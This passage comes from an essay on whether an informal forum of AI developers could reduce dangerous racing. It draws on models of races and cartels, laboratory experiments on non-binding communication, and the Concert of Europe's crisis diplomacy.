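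In their simulation with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster if decisiveness is above 6 and lowers it otherwise. Decisiveness is the degree to which a lead in capability, rather than luck, determines who wins. When it is high, closely matched rivals have a strong reason to skimp on safety because a tiny lead settles the race. When it is lower, skimping gains them little, and they soon become more careful. A weak developer that doesn't know its rival's capability adjusts much less, so secrecy is more dangerous in that case.

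The two models are consistent, since Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite. Even in that case, public information is more dangerous than private information only if enmity is high and skill matters enough compared with skimping on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues also confirm that teams that don't know their own capability are never more dangerous than teams that do. But no forum could make teams ignorant of their own capability, and frontier developers know a good deal about their own progress.

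Decisiveness can change, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much extra effort would achieve. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the Americans could forecast the remaining work accurately. They greatly increased spending and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

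Emery-Xu and colleagues' strongest example in favor of openness is the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented the race by credibly sharing their true capabilities. But Khrushchev's boast was also a claim about capabilities, and it made the Americans' beliefs less accurate because they could not easily check it. Their model doesn't cover such claims, because each side in it either knows the truth about its rival or receives no information.

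Emery-Xu and colleagues' example of harmful openness is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in the same month. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority, but he sped it up after the launch, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence for it. They also concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, and they use how certain people sounded about future progress as a rough guide.

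Safety depends on how decisive the developers believe the race to be. If members of an AI forum convinced one another that the finish was near, everyone would have a stronger reason to skimp on safety, even if the members disclosed nothing else. News that a rival is far ahead may do less harm. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable.

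Several AI companies run powerful models at the same time, so a company that loses the race can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues add this possibility to a model of the race and find that it raises the risk whatever the teams know about one another. One reason is that each team gets only part of the benefit of its own care. If teams know only their own capability and enmity is below its maximum, the weakest teams become more careful, but moderately strong teams, which are more likely to win, become the most dangerous.

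### Better information that is still incomplete

Members of a forum will seldom learn everything they want to know about a rival. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard and Jensen, 2016) shows that a partial improvement in information can make war more likely, even if complete information would prevent it.

Suppose State A demands part of a territory worth 100 from State B, and a war would leave A with 10. There is a 70 percent chance that B is tough and will give up only up to 30, a 10 percent chance that it is middling and will give up to 60, and a 20 percent chance that it is soft and will give up to 90. A does best by demanding 30, which B always accepts. Demanding 60 would bring A only 25 on average, and demanding 90 would bring it 26.

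A then learns at a meeting only whether B is tough. If B is not tough, A does best to demand 90, which now yields about 63 on average, compared with 60 from the safer demand. A middling B refuses and fights, so the chance of war rises from zero to 10 percent. If A could also tell a middling B from a soft one, it would always make a demand that B accepts. An AI developer that learned a rival was not fully determined might likewise demand too much.

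### Unverified reports between rivals who meet again

Members of a forum usually expect to deal with one another for years. Balsgaard turned Baliga and Sjöström's game into a repeated one, in which a state that arms may provoke its rival to arm too. The fear of setting off an arms race can restrain even aggressive states. Cooperation therefore becomes less likely when a larger share of states never arm, because an aggressive state then has less retaliation to fear.

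Rivals can retaliate against cheating only if they notice it. Economists know this problem from cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high but can secretly offer discounts. A firm that loses sales can't tell whether a rival has undercut it or the market is weak. AI developers that agree to restraint have to solve the same problem of trust, although their restraint could protect the public, whereas cartels harm their customers.

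Awaya and Krishna (2016) showed in *On Communication and Collusion* that firms can sustain higher prices by reporting their sales to one another, even though nobody can verify the reports. They assumed that each firm sees only its own sales, which fluctuate so much that a rival's secret discount is hard to detect. They also assumed that the firms' sales rise and fall together when all charge similar prices, and less closely when one firm undercuts the others.

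Suppose Companies A and B have the same kind of month, good or bad, 90 percent of the time while both keep to the agreed price. At the end of each month they simultaneously report "good" or "bad", and a price war follows if the reports differ. If A has had a good month and B reports honestly, a truthful report from A will match B's 90 percent of the time and a lie only 10 percent, so A tells the truth to avoid a price war.

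If A secretly cuts its price, it can no longer infer from its own sales what kind of month B has had. Suppose the two companies' sales become completely unrelated and B's months are still equally likely to be good or bad. Whatever A reports, it will then match B's report only half the time, and the chance of a price war rises from 10 to 50 percent. A would be willing to lie to hide the discount, but it doesn't know which report will match B's. The companies would have no reason to care about matching reports in a single meeting, but they do here because the future of their agreement depends on it.

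The scheme sometimes punishes honest companies, and in the example an honest pair has a 10 percent chance of starting a price war each month. In Awaya and Krishna's model, companies get close to perfect cooperation only if their sales are very closely linked when they are honest. As with one-off cheap talk, the companies could also ignore each other's reports.

AI developers would need some private observation to take the place of sales. If two of them agreed to train models at the same pace and used similar methods, they might run into similar faults at about the same time. A developer that secretly sped up would then have trouble guessing how many faults to report. But if the developers used different methods, honest reports would often disagree, and they would learn little from the exchange about who was cheating.

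*Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports* describes another use of unverified reports. Firms in a cartel often agree on market shares, and an unexpected swing in demand can give one firm more than its share. If that firm reports this promptly, the cartel can agree to shift some sales back to the others instead of punishing it with a price war. The reports help even if the true figures become public later, because the firms can respond sooner. Similarly, an AI company that finished a model unexpectedly early could tell its rivals before they concluded that it had broken an agreement, and offer to delay the release.

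### When openness shows members how to cheat

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) shows that a cartel can sustain higher profits when members keep their actions and results private from one another, because a well-informed member can find more profitable ways to break the agreement. The paper set out to explain why several cartels had worked to maintain this privacy.

Suppose Companies A and B have agreed not to release a model before outside experts have tested it. By breaking the agreement, A would gain 10 if B's next model is far from ready and 2 if it is nearly ready, and A considers these equally likely. A would also lose 8 because the agreement would collapse. If B reports its progress truthfully, A breaks the agreement whenever B is far from ready. If A knows nothing about B's progress, it expects to gain only 6 by breaking the agreement, which is less than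 the 8 it would lose, so it keeps the agreement.

In an earlier version of the paper, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) gave conditions under which privacy is best for cartels whose members each monopolize their home market and stay out of one another's markets. Such a member needs to know little about its rivals to do its part.

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, describes a real bidding cartel that chose in advance which member would win each contract. When the cartel feared that a member would defect, it did not tell the designated losers what the winner would bid. A loser who wanted to steal the contract had to guess how low to bid and might still lose. The paper shows that the winner can make guessing even harder by choosing its bid partly at random.

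Firms in Awaya and Krishna's model need information to catch cheats, while those in Sugaya and Wolitzky's are better off without information that shows when cheating is profitable. A single disclosure can both expose cheating and show when it would be profitable. An AI developer's account of last year's accidents would probably reveal less about when to overtake it than a monthly update on its next model. This suggests that forum members should discuss past events more freely than present plans, though late reports also give a cheat more time before being caught.

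A trusted intermediary could choose what to pass on. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study competing firms that use the same pricing algorithm, which observes demand or costs and discloses only part of that information to the firms. The firms' joint profit is highest under "upper censorship", which reveals conditions below some threshold and hides the exact conditions above it. When the information is about demand, this keeps firms from learning how strong a boom is, because undercutting would be most tempting in a strong boom. The staff of an informal forum, however, couldn't observe members' progress for themselves, so they would depend on what members chose to tell them.

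### How peace talks can encourage arming

The prospect of a meeting can also change what rivals do beforehand. In Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2017), *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, two states secretly decide whether to arm and then negotiate over a prize. Direct talks reduce the chance of war in any given dispute, because each side learns something about the other's strength. But the risk of war also deters states from arming, so talks that reduce this risk make arming more attractive.

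A simplified example shows how talks that settle some disputes can still increase the total number of wars. Suppose arming is worthwhile as long as an armed state has less than a 20 percent chance of going to war, and wars break out only between two armed states. Without talks, all such pairs fight. Each state then arms 20 percent of the time, since arming would stop being worthwhile if its rival armed more often, and 4 percent of disputes end in war. If talks settle half the disputes between armed states, each state can arm 40 percent of the time before the risk returns to 20 percent. Both are then armed in 16 percent of disputes, and half of those end in war, so the overall rate of war doubles to 8 percent.

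Meirowitz and colleagues' model also allows wars that involve unarmed states, and their result requires that the cost of arming be neither very low nor very high. For AI developers, arming might mean secretly building up computing power before a dispute. A developer that counted on a forum to ease the dispute afterwards could be more aggressive. The argument applies less well to a forum that meets before its members decide whether to build up, since the states in the model talk only after arming.

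A mediator can avoid the problem without any power to inspect, pay or punish. Each state privately tells her whether it is strong or weak, and she then proposes a settlement to both. She must usually offer strong states better terms, or they would fight, but this tempts weak states to claim to be strong. So she sometimes leaves a strong state unaware that its opponent is weak, and it accepts less than it would have demanded had it known. This lowers the reward both for pretending to be strong and for becoming strong, so fewer states arm, even though the mediator is only trying to settle the current dispute.

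Meirowitz and colleagues compare this to "shuttle diplomacy", in which a mediator such as Henry Kissinger carries messages between the parties before a summit. An AI forum's chair could similarly take private reports from members. But the method works only if the parties let the mediator control the talks and don't negotiate without her, and most forums bring their members into direct contact.

### Private reassurance and public pledges

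Whether outsiders hear about the talks also matters. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two groups whose members meet generation after generation. Normal groups are in an assurance game, while bad groups always choose conflict. The older person in each meeting remembers only whether the opponent they met when young seemed hostile, and that memory is sometimes wrong. The older person can send the younger one a private message of reassurance, but doing so lowers their own payoff.

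If the payoffs are the same as in the assurance game, where Companies A and B needed to be two-thirds sure of each other's restraint, the same threshold applies here. A reassuring message helps only if it raises the listener's confidence to that threshold. If sending it requires too little sacrifice, bad groups send it so often that it no longer persuades anyone, and if it requires too much, nobody sends it. Between these extremes, normal groups sometimes send it after an alarming experience, which prevents some conflicts. Messages that require no sacrifice convey nothing in the basic model, although they can become partly informative if sending them is even slightly more burdensome for bad groups than for normal ones.

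Private reassurance does not shorten conflicts that have already begun. Two normal groups in conflict stop only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If people make such mistakes 10 percent of the time, a conflict lasts ten periods on average, with or without messages.

Even a small chance of a leak changes this. Later generations may trust each other permanently if outsiders learn that reassurance succeeded, or distrust each other permanently if outsiders learn that it failed. Permanent trust and permanent distrust can both be equilibria under the same conditions. Leaked failures can also make conflicts last longer without making distrust permanent. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov recommend public pledges if one publicly known success would be enough for people to forgive past conflicts, and private back-channels otherwise. They also cite Katagiri and Min, who studied documents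 from the Berlin Crisis and found that leaders often believed private statements more than public ones.

Companies also change their leaders, and a new head of research may know little about past dealings with a rival beyond how the last ones went. A company might try to reassure a rival by privately showing it an embarrassing test result. If that went badly and the press found out, the company's next head of research would have good reason not to try it again. A forum that meets in private but attracts a lot of press attention runs this risk.

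### Why rivals refuse inspection

Inspection would remove much of the guesswork between rivals, but they seldom agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) point out that two arming states could often keep the same balance of power at lower cost if both armed less. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word may also learn things that help its rival defeat it. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they cannot reach an agreement.

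In 1961, an inspection could have eased American fears that the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles, but it would also have revealed that the Soviets had only four and where they were. Baliga and Sjöström's inspection game also includes a weak state that is safer if its rival remains unsure of its strength. In Coe and Vaynman's account, even states that fully comply with an agreement can fear that inspections will expose their weaknesses, so a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating.

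Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. They estimate that these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq, for example, had reason to fear that what inspectors learned about its sites and security forces would help the United States attack.

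AI companies and governments have similar worries. To confirm that a developer isn't secretly training a stronger model, an inspector might need to see its code, data and training runs, which competitors would most like to copy. Suppose Company B will sign an agreement only if inspectors can examine at least six of Company A's ten data centers, but A will open no more than four because it fears its methods will be copied. The two can't agree, even if both would keep their promises. A might open all ten to a device that recorded how much computing power each center used without revealing what it was used for. But B would accept this only if those records were enough to tell whether A was complying.

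Until rivals can check compliance without exposing secrets, they may accept only an informal forum, because each member decides what to reveal there. A forum should then be compared with no communication, since the rivals would not accept inspection. Members who refuse inspection to protect their secrets will also withhold those secrets from the forum, but they may still share facts about accidents and common dangers, which help a competitor less.

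## Laboratory experiments on communication without enforcement

In a prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player should race even after the other side has promised restraint. Experimenters have tested this since the 1950s by letting people talk before they choose, without enforcing what they say. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Sally (1995) analyzed 35 years of these experiments and found that talking raised cooperation significantly. Pure self-interest explained people's choices poorly and even gave the wrong direction for the effect of monetary stakes.

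### How much talking helps

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from experiments on social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Communication increased cooperation by an average of 1.01 standard deviations, which is a large effect. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk cooperated more than about 84 percent of those who could not.

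The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, so the 84 percent figure rises to about 89 percent for discussion and falls to about 68 percent for writing. Talking also helped more in larger groups. The experiments with written messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that AI developers would gain more from meeting than from exchanging letters.

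Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, weighs two explanations for why talking increases cooperation in games that people play only once. Talking may make strangers feel like one group, or it may invoke a social norm, such as keeping one's word. She favors the second explanation. If she is right, a forum would work best on the people who attend it. A head of safety who promised restraint at a meeting might feel bound by that promise, but the chief executive who sets the release date would not have made one.

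### Talk and punishment

Several users share a common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, and whatever one takes is no longer available to the others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) created a version of this problem in the laboratory. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, some could only punish one another, and some could do both. They concluded that groups can govern themselves, contrary to a common assumption in political theory that people facing strong temptation cannot make credible commitments unless an outside authority enforces them. Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, take this line of work to suggest that talk alone may be enough for users to manage a commons efficiently.

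Punishment in such experiments usually means paying to reduce someone else's earnings. Janssen, Lee and Tyson report that experimenters have repeatedly found effects of both punishment and cheap talk, although conventional economic theory would predict none from either. A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a more realistic game, in which the benefit of each further contribution varied. Punishment did not increase cooperation or the yield of the resource, whether or not the group could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better.

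An informal forum's inability to punish may therefore matter less than it seems. But even if AI developers were willing to punish a cheat themselves, they would still have to find out who had cheated, and the forum has no power to inspect.

### Promises in an assurance game

In an assurance game, players who trust each other have no reason to race, so talk can more easily prevent a race. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, studied a game of this kind, in which one choice is safer but the other is better for both players if both make it. Pairs always reached the better outcome when both players sent a message first, but not always when only one did. In another game, which included a cooperative strategy, messages from one player helped, but messages from both did not always reduce failures.

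Aumann objected that a player who intends to race will also promise restraint. Charness tested whether timing matters by having some subjects send a message before choosing an action and others after. Pairs coordinated better when the message came first. This makes sense because a player who has already decided to race can use a message only to influence the other side, while an undecided player may settle on a plan by announcing it. AI developers might therefore benefit more from meeting before they fix their release dates than afterwards.

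*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared talk with evidence of past conduct. In the experiment, 260 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, played three games for ten rounds each, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair announced an intended action. In others, one player saw what the partner had done in the previous round with someone else. A control group had neither.

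The three games were a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and "chicken", in which each player does best by pressing on while the other gives way, but both do worst if neither gives way. The first three columns show how often players cooperated. The last two show how often a player's action matched their message or their previous action.

| Game | No information | Messages | Past actions | Messages that came true | Past actions repeated |
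|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 22% | 40% | 40% | 63% | 72% |
| Assurance game | 61% | 84% | 76% | 89% | 80% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 63% | 54% | 67% |

Messages were a better guide to behavior than past actions in the assurance game, but past actions were better in the other two games, where a speaker can gain by lying. The increases in the prisoner's dilemma are statistically significant, but the rise in cooperation in the assurance game is not, since there were only three sessions of each kind. Messages did significantly increase the share of pairs in the assurance game who made the same choice, from 51 to 84 percent.

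These results also show how much a listener could learn from a message. In the prisoner's dilemma, 39 percent of the players who sent messages cooperated, compared with 51 percent of those who promised to cooperate and 15 percent of those who announced that they would not. A promise should therefore have raised a listener's estimate of the chance of cooperation by 12 percentage points, while an announcement of defection should have lowered it by 24. The second change is larger partly because such announcements were rarer. In the assurance game a promise was even less informative, because 83 percent of all senders cooperated and the rate among those who promised to was only slightly higher, at 92 percent.

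The assurance game in this experiment was unusually favorable to honesty. A player who raced received 55 points whatever the partner did, so players could not gain by tricking their partners into holding back, and Aumann's objection did not apply. If, as seems likely, an AI developer that raced would earn more when its rival held back, its promises would be less reliable than the table suggests.

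### When words and deeds disagree

A company's rivals hear its promises and also see what it has recently done. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2006), 240 people played the same three games, but the receiver of a message also saw the sender's previous action. Results were generally at least as good as with only a message or only an action when the two matched, but about as poor as with neither when they conflicted. Overall, having both was no better than having one and was often worse.

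Suppose Company B releases a model without outside tests and, a month later, promises at a forum to slow down. This evidence suggests that the promise would not offset the release, and it might leave Company A as uncertain as if the companies had never met.

In half of the sessions, receivers could also see the sender's previous message, so they could tell whether the sender had lied to the last partner. Senders were more truthful under this rule. An AI forum could do something similar by keeping minutes, without inspecting anyone. If a member said in March that it would release nothing before the summer and then released a model in April, the others could compare what it said with what it did. This would work for public conduct such as releases, but not for a training run that nobody outside the company knows about.

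Some experiments have found less benefit from talk. Bracht and Feltovich used a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to trust an allocator, who can then share the proceeds or keep them. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see the allocator's previous decision, but messages from the allocator had little effect. In a 1997 public goods experiment by Wilson and Sell, either talk or observation on its own reduced contributions. Duffy and Feltovich, who cite that experiment, doubt that its results apply to their own games because its control group received no feedback.

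### Competing firms

Experiments on markets with only a few sellers come closest to the situation of AI companies. Restraint in these experiments, as in cartel models, means keeping prices high.

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), 168 students played firms in markets of two, four, six or eight. In each round, every firm chose a price between 0 and 100, and the cheapest firm served all 300 customers. In the main experiment, the same firms competed for 29 rounds without talking, then for 24 more with a minute of typed chat before each. The average selling prices were as follows:

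| Firms in the market | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once the firms could talk. Firms in four-firm markets gained the most, because they could barely cooperate before talking but cooperated well afterward. Firms in two-firm markets gained the least, because they already managed some restraint without talking.

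When eight firms could talk, the price averaged 55, which is surprising because in theory selfish firms should have undercut each other. The price fell as the rounds went on, but it still averaged about 39 over the last five. After round 20 of each phase, there was always a five-in-six chance of another round, so a firm could expect six more rounds, counting the current one. If eight firms share the market at some price, each earns an eighth of the total profit per round, or six-eighths of one round's profit over six rounds. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly a full round's profit at once, so it earns more by cheating even if it earns nothing afterwards.

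Larger groups found restraint harder to maintain. Agreements to charge the full price of 100 lasted 16 rounds on average with four firms and fewer than four rounds with eight. Once the price had fallen, firms seldom got it back to 100, even though they were still talking. Eight AI developers in a forum might likewise find it easier to prevent a race than to stop one.

The best number of members probably depends on the kind of competition. In *Why factors facilitating collusion may not predict cartel occurrence*, firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Groups of two, four and six did about equally well when they could talk, but larger groups did worse when they couldn't, so the gain from talking kept rising with the number of firms.

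Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for some four-firm markets, letting the firms talk in the first phase and turning the chat off before the second. The average price in the silent phase was 67, compared with 6 in markets that had not yet talked. Practice alone did not explain this, because firms that never talked in either phase charged less than 6 on average in the second. There were only six markets of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that a forum's influence could outlast its meetings.

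The firms' chat was not binding, but after every round the computer showed each firm the prices that all the others had charged, so no firm could cheat in secret. Two AI developers that agreed to train smaller models would lack this automatic, perfect verification, and the experiment can't show whether their agreement would survive without it.

### Plans, threats and promises

Talk about plans may also be more useful than accurate reports about the past. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, compared verifiable "hard" information about firms' recent conduct with unverifiable "soft" information about their intentions. Hard information raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. Firms that want to cooperate have to agree on what to do next, and records of past conduct aren't enough for that. Fonseca and Normann report that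 in earlier experiments, one-sided price announcements typically lost their effect over time, while discussions among all the firms could keep prices up. A company's public pledge is closer to a one-sided announcement than to a discussion.

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, looked at which messages mattered. In their two-period game, 346 students played as firms and chose a low, medium or high price in each period. In the first period, each firm earned 60 points if both chose high. If one chose medium and the other high, the medium-priced firm earned 114 and the high-priced firm lost 24. In the second period, each firm earned 120 if both chose high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low.

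Two firms that chose high in every period earned 180 each. A firm that cheated in the first period earned 144 in total if both firms then chose low, but 204 if both chose medium. Cheating was therefore unprofitable only if the victim threatened the harshest punishment and the cheating firm believed the threat.

All subjects first played ten rounds of this game without talking, each round with a new partner, and by the tenth round only 4 percent chose the high price in the first period. In the next ten rounds, some subjects could pick messages from a menu. When the menu covered only the first period, cooperation rose briefly and then almost vanished. With a longer menu, subjects could also say what they would do if the other side cheated, but many threatened too mild a punishment, and by the last round only 12 percent chose the high price. With free typed chat, cooperation fell at first but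 then recovered, and 72 percent chose the high price in the last round.

Cooper and Kühn had two assistants classify every message. In the version with free chat before the game, subjects who received an explicit threat of low prices were 26 percentage points less likely to cheat. Receiving a promise of trustworthy behavior made no significant difference. Subjects who sent such a promise were 19 points less likely to cheat, and those who sent an explicit threat were 40 points less likely. The last two differences may not be causal, because subjects who already meant to cooperate may have been more likely to send such messages.

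This fits the theoretical argument that a warning can be more informative than an assurance. For AI developers, an explicit threat might be "if you release without outside tests, we will leave the agreement the same day". This threat would deter only a rival that expected the others to notice the release.

Another group, which could also chat between the two periods, cooperated the most. In theory, the second chat should have destroyed cooperation, because both sides would then prefer to forgive the cheat and choose high in the second period, making the earlier threat empty. Victims did forgive more often. After being cheated, 65 percent chose high, compared with 45 percent when no second chat was possible. Cooper and Kühn think this group cooperated more because victims could scold cheaters. More than half of the conversations after a betrayal included a reproach, and nearly half included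 an apology.

*Credible communication and cooperation*, by contrast, reports that early messages in another two-stage game helped less when the players could talk again midway. It is therefore unclear whether frequent meetings strengthen or weaken an agreement. Embarrassment may also matter less between companies than between two students, because the delegate who is scolded may not be the person who broke the promise.

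### How far the results carry over

The sums of money in these experiments were small. In Cooper and Kühn's game, a subject who cheated an honest partner and escaped punishment gained 54 points, worth about 42 cents. People who keep their word when breaking it would gain them only cents may still break it for a lead in a market worth billions. Sally's finding that stakes don't affect behavior the way self-interest predicts is a reason not to assume this, but the range of stakes in student experiments is tiny compared with what an AI company could win or lose.

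In Duffy and Feltovich's games and in both price-setting experiments, everyone knew the payoffs, and no player was secretly stronger than the rest. Players could be wrong only about what the others would do. These experiments are therefore relevant to mistakes about intentions, but they can't show whether a forum would correct a developer's estimate of how far ahead its rival is.

Most of these experiments also measure cooperation rather than belief. Balliet and Van Lange report that people who expect others to cooperate tend to cooperate more themselves, so talk may work partly by changing expectations. But in Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, half of the subjects who received a promise cooperated, although they could expect about 41 points from cooperating and 61 from defecting. Better information cannot explain that choice unless they also wanted to return the other player's cooperation.

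A closer test would give players unequal and secret capabilities, let them trade safety for speed, and pay them for accurate guesses about each other before and after they talked. A 2005 experiment by Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, described by Duffy and Feltovich, came nearer to this. Subjects had to guess correctly, and senders earned money if the receiver of their message guessed right. Messages tended to be truthful, receivers tended to believe them, and talking improved earnings much more than watching what others did. Two AI developers would be in a similar position if each had seen part of the evidence for a shared danger and neither stood to gain from the other's mistake.

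## The Concert of Europe as a test of forum diplomacy

Nineteenth-century European governments hid their plans from one another and could lose provinces, so their meetings are a harder test of what talk can do than the laboratory experiments.

In March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to fight on against Napoleon and then to keep the peace together for twenty years. That September, the Congress of Vienna met to redraw the map of Europe. In November 1815, after Napoleon's final defeat, the four allies promised to "renew their Meetings at fixed periods", and in 1818 they admitted France. Historians call this practice the Concert of Europe. Lindley's *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics* describes it as the first forum in which several states managed crises together in peacetime.

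The Concert had no inspectors and no mandate to verify that states kept to the Vienna settlement, which makes it the closest historical case of a forum that only talks. The match is imperfect because the Concert's members threatened one another with their own armies, though it had none itself, and because the Congress of Vienna did some joint fact-finding. Governments disagreed about how many people lived in the territories they were dividing, so in December 1814 they set up a statistical committee, which produced agreed figures within four weeks.

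Before the Concert, European states held peace conferences after wars but not to manage crises. Lindley notes that a dispatch traveled at most 100 kilometers a day in the mid-eighteenth century, so news from London took about three weeks to reach Venice. If five states can talk only in pairs, they need ten meetings for each to meet all the others. The Austrian foreign minister, Metternich, said before one meeting with his British counterpart, Castlereagh, that he would achieve more in a few days than in six months of writing.

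### Five hypotheses and a crisis without a forum

Lindley tests five hypotheses about the Concert, four of which have a negative version:

- A forum increases transparency, or else it spreads misinformation.
- The prospect of better information encourages states to cooperate.
- Better information calms unwarranted fears, or else it confirms states' fears.
- Better information corrects excessive optimism about a war or a negotiation, or else it helps a state plan an attack.
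- Better information clarifies what each side wants and will risk. This leads to a deal, a successful threat or a deadlock that both sides accept, or else it makes the conflict worse.

Lindley expects a forum to spread more truth than falsehood, partly because a diplomat who suspects a lie can question the speaker in person and quickly compare notes with allies. AI developers could do the same with a rival's account of its plans. But comparing notes exposes a lie only if the rival has told different stories or someone already knows the truth.

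For comparison, Lindley looks at a crisis that resembled the later ones in place, participants and severity but had no forum. Russia went to war with Turkey in 1768, and its victories brought Russian troops to Austria's border. Austria feared having to join the war, and Prussia feared it would spread across Europe. From 1769, Russia, Austria and Prussia negotiated in pairs over a plan in which Russia would withdraw from the Austrian border and all three would take land from Poland.

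Russia accepted in January 1772. An epidemic and unrest at home had made it more willing to settle, and an alliance between Turkey and Austria alarmed it, especially when it heard that Turkey had sent Austria silver under it. The British ambassador in Constantinople had told the French government about the payment. The French told Frederick of Prussia, who told the Russians because he knew how they would react. Austria held out for several more months and got the largest share. Poland lost a third of its territory and half its people, but the three powers did not fight one another. Lindley thinks a conference might have brought this outcome sooner but would not have changed it.

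### Poland and Saxony, 1814–15

The most dangerous dispute at the Congress of Vienna was again about Poland. Russia had 200,000 troops in Poland and wanted to keep the territory. Part of it had once been Prussian, so Russia offered to support Prussia's claim to the kingdom of Saxony in exchange. Britain and Austria feared that this would bring Russian power deep into central Europe.

At first, talking made things worse. In October, Tsar Alexander told Talleyrand, the French representative, that his army was in Poland and added, "Let them drive me out if they can!" By December it was clear that Russia would get most of Poland. Austria and Britain had backed Prussia's claim to Saxony on condition that Russia took less. So Austria now resisted the claim, and Britain's Castlereagh offered Prussia only part of Saxony, with compensation elsewhere. On 30 December, Prince Hardenberg of Prussia replied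 that refusing to recognize his country's annexation of all of Saxony was "tantamount to a declaration of war".

On 3 January 1815, Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty in which each promised 150,000 troops if one of them was attacked. Alexander had heard rumors of it by the next day and asked Castlereagh whether they were true. Lindley quotes a historian who says Castlereagh's reply "could have left him little doubt". Alexander stopped supporting Prussia's demand for all of Saxony and urged a compromise. Prussia, the weakest of the great powers, had to settle for two-fifths of Saxony and some land on the Rhine.

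Lindley considers this the clearest case of a forum correcting a miscalculation. Because the leaders were all in one city, three of them could form an alliance and a fourth could learn of it within a day. If he is right, Alexander and Hardenberg had underestimated their opponents' resolve and learned of their mistake from Castlereagh before any troops marched.

But Castlereagh's reply was more than talk, since three governments had just committed themselves to fight. The treaty also changed the situation Prussia was trying to judge. Hardenberg may have been right in December that his opponents were divided, in which case he was responding to a new coalition rather than correcting an earlier mistake. Lindley quotes no statement by Alexander or Hardenberg attributing his retreat to the new information, so the case rests mainly on the timing.

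In a similar episode among AI developers, Company A might prepare to release a model without outside tests, believing that its three main rivals will each respond alone. The rivals meet at a forum, agree to jointly ask regulators to block the release, and tell A. A might well back down after learning how determined its rivals are, but it would have no reason to fear them less.

### Belgium, Greece and Naples

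In August 1830 the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule, and that November the five powers opened a conference in London. They agreed within three months that Belgium should be independent. The next summer the Dutch attacked, and the Belgians appealed to France. French troops drove the Dutch back but stayed. The British foreign minister, Palmerston, wrote that the French must leave "or we shall have a general war, and war in a few days". France withdrew in September.

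While the conference was still sitting in London, the British ambassador in Paris persuaded the French government with a blunt warning, supported by his Austrian, Prussian and Russian colleagues. Such a conversation could have taken place in any capital with embassies, whether or not a conference was meeting elsewhere.

The same happened in 1832, when the Dutch still refused to give up Antwerp. France was ready to expel them alone, which might have brought in Prussia. Britain and France agreed in October to act together, partly because Prussia had said in Paris that it would not resist a joint operation. The French and British also exchanged some important information at the London conference, which Lindley rates as helpful but perhaps not crucial. Russia walked out over the Anglo-French plan, the conference stopped meeting, and a serious war scare followed before the Dutch withdrew. Belgium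 and the Netherlands did not sign a final treaty until 1839.

False information helped to keep the peace between Russia and Turkey in the early 1820s. When Greek Christians rose against Turkish rule in 1821, Russia came close to war with Turkey on their behalf. To prevent this, Metternich sent Tsar Alexander exaggerated police and diplomatic reports from around Europe to persuade him that the Greeks were part of a wider revolutionary danger. He also reminded Alexander of his promises not to act alone. By the middle of 1822, Alexander had decided against war.

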